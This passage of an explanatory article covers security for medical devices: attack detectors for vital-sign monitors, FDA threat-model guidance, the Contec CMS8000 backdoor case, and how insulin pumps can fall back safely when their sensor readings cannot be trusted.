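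The researchers tested the detector on two sets of intensive-care recordings and one from wearable sensors, using no glucose signals. For the smallest manipulations, it caught 73.3%, 72.5% and 68.2% of attacks, 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more than the best existing detector they tried.

Hasan and colleagues explain that no public dataset of this kind contains labelled real attacks, because attacking patients is a crime and staging attacks on equipment in use would be dangerous. They therefore added four kinds of false data to clean recordings: spikes, frozen values, gradual drifts and constant offsets. They acknowledge that other kinds of attack would be missing from the training data, a weakness that has badly reduced the performance of industrial detectors.

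The paper names two possible goals, hiding a real emergency and causing false alarms so that staff stop trusting the monitor. The generated attacks are not tailored to either, because a program picks the sensor and type of attack at random, regardless of the patient's condition. The drifts and offsets, as defined in the paper, only raise readings, but an attacker hiding a dangerously fast heartbeat would have to lower the heart rate reading.

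A final filter, meant to reduce false alarms, could also cancel real ones. It cancels an alarm if all the readings are medically possible and none has changed too quickly. Hasan and colleagues argue that an outside attacker would struggle to meet these conditions and still deceive the staff. But in their threat model, the attacker roughly knows the possible ranges. If a maker applied a similar filter to glucose readings, a steady false reading of 110 would pass both tests while the true level stayed at 300.

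A second measurement is more dependable if the attacker can't reach it. Many people with diabetes already have a finger-prick meter, which measures glucose in a drop of blood. If the sensor reads 110 and the meter reads 300, the user knows something is wrong, whether the attacker wanted to raise or lower the dose. The meter only helps when someone uses it, so a device could prompt the user to test when its readings stop matching the insulin's expected effect.

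### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It issued its current guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), on 3 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are not binding but advises companies to check their practices against them. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) says that the new edition adds no technical requirements and mainly aligns the text with a new quality management regulation. Makers should still provide a threat model, a security architecture and test results, and for connected devices they must also list the software components.

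The FDA set out what a threat model should contain in its 2023 edition. It asked makers to:

- identify risks and protections across the whole system, including the devices and networks it connects to
- state their assumptions about the system and its surroundings
- cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance, updates and disposal

In one example of an assumption, the FDA advised makers to treat a hospital network as hostile and suppose that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages on it. This assumption specifies the attacker's abilities but not its goal. Altering messages could cause either error in the dosing example, and dropping them could prevent insulin delivery. A maker that followed this advice could not simply assume, as GlucOS does, that the sensor's messages arrive intact. It would have to authenticate them or show what happens when they are false.

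The 2023 edition also advised makers to judge how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, because they can't reliably estimate the probability of an attack from past data. This avoids much of the difficulty of choosing a prior over the attacker's goals. Makers still have to judge how bad each outcome would be, and an analysis that covers only overdose could satisfy much of the guidance while missing the danger of underdose.

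Many makers may not assess security adequately. Elnawawy and colleagues examined public documents for 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the FDA had approved by 2022. They judged that more than 80% of the makers either gave no information about their security assessment or used inadequate methods, though some may have done more than they published. The study also argues that testing devices one at a time is not enough. An attacker who can read but not change an insulin pump's messages may seem harmless when the pump is tested alone, but could use those messages to choose more convincing false glucose readings.

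### A backdoor or a bad design?

Sometimes it's unclear whether there is an attacker. In January 2025, CISA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs. Its software contained a fixed internet address outside the hospital. The monitor could fetch files from that address, overwrite its own software with them, and send patient data there. CISA called this a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in.

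Claroty, which secures medical and industrial equipment, examined the monitor and thought poor design was more likely. The manufacturer's instructions told hospitals to assign the same address to a central monitoring computer on their own network, and Claroty believed someone had made this example setting permanent. A spy would be unlikely to publish the address in a manual, but a deliberate backdoor is still possible because its designer might have made it look like a mistake.

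Before acting, hospitals didn't need to know whether the manufacturer meant harm, because whoever controlled the outside address could exploit the weakness either way. The FDA knew of no resulting injuries but advised hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and use them only at the bedside. The manufacturer's intent matters more for later decisions, such as whether to trust its software updates or buy its other products.

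If a hospital disconnected the monitors, a nurse at a central screen would no longer see a patient's oxygen level fall, and someone would have to watch at the bedside instead. For patients who depended on remote monitoring, the FDA advised hospitals to switch to a different monitor.

### When stopping is dangerous

Insulin pumps have the same problem, but it is more severe. Some proposed defences freeze the pump when they detect an attack. This is a good response to an overdose, but if the attacker wants to withhold insulin, freezing the pump does it for them. Venugopalan and colleagues learned from using GlucOS that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin remains active. Their biological invariant was also violated 9.0% of the time in 90 days of Bob's data, without any attack, so a device that shut down permanently at the first violation would have been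 unusable. No violation lasted longer than 65 minutes, and exercise caused all the longer ones in the week that the team reviewed with him.

A short pause in insulin delivery is usually safer than a long one. In the 2021 simulations, faults that reduced insulin tended to do less harm than faults that increased it, because the controller could catch up afterwards. But those simulations lasted only about 12 hours, and the worst harm from a lack of insulin can take days to develop. A maker could allow an automatic stop for a limited time and require a new reason to extend it.

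If the device can no longer rely on its sensor, it can reasonably fall back on the person's usual background dose, without corrections. In the simple dosing example, this would keep someone at 110 close to 110. Someone at 300 would stay too high but would not climb further for lack of background insulin. Someone whose glucose was already low would still need to eat sugar, and the pump would need to stop. The background dose is therefore a temporary measure until the user can do a finger-prick test, and the device should sound an alarm loud enough to wake them.

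The maker should also assume that an attacker can trigger the fallback on purpose. If this can happen every night, users must be able to tolerate the effects, including broken sleep. Otherwise they will turn the protection off, as operators do with alarms that go off too often.
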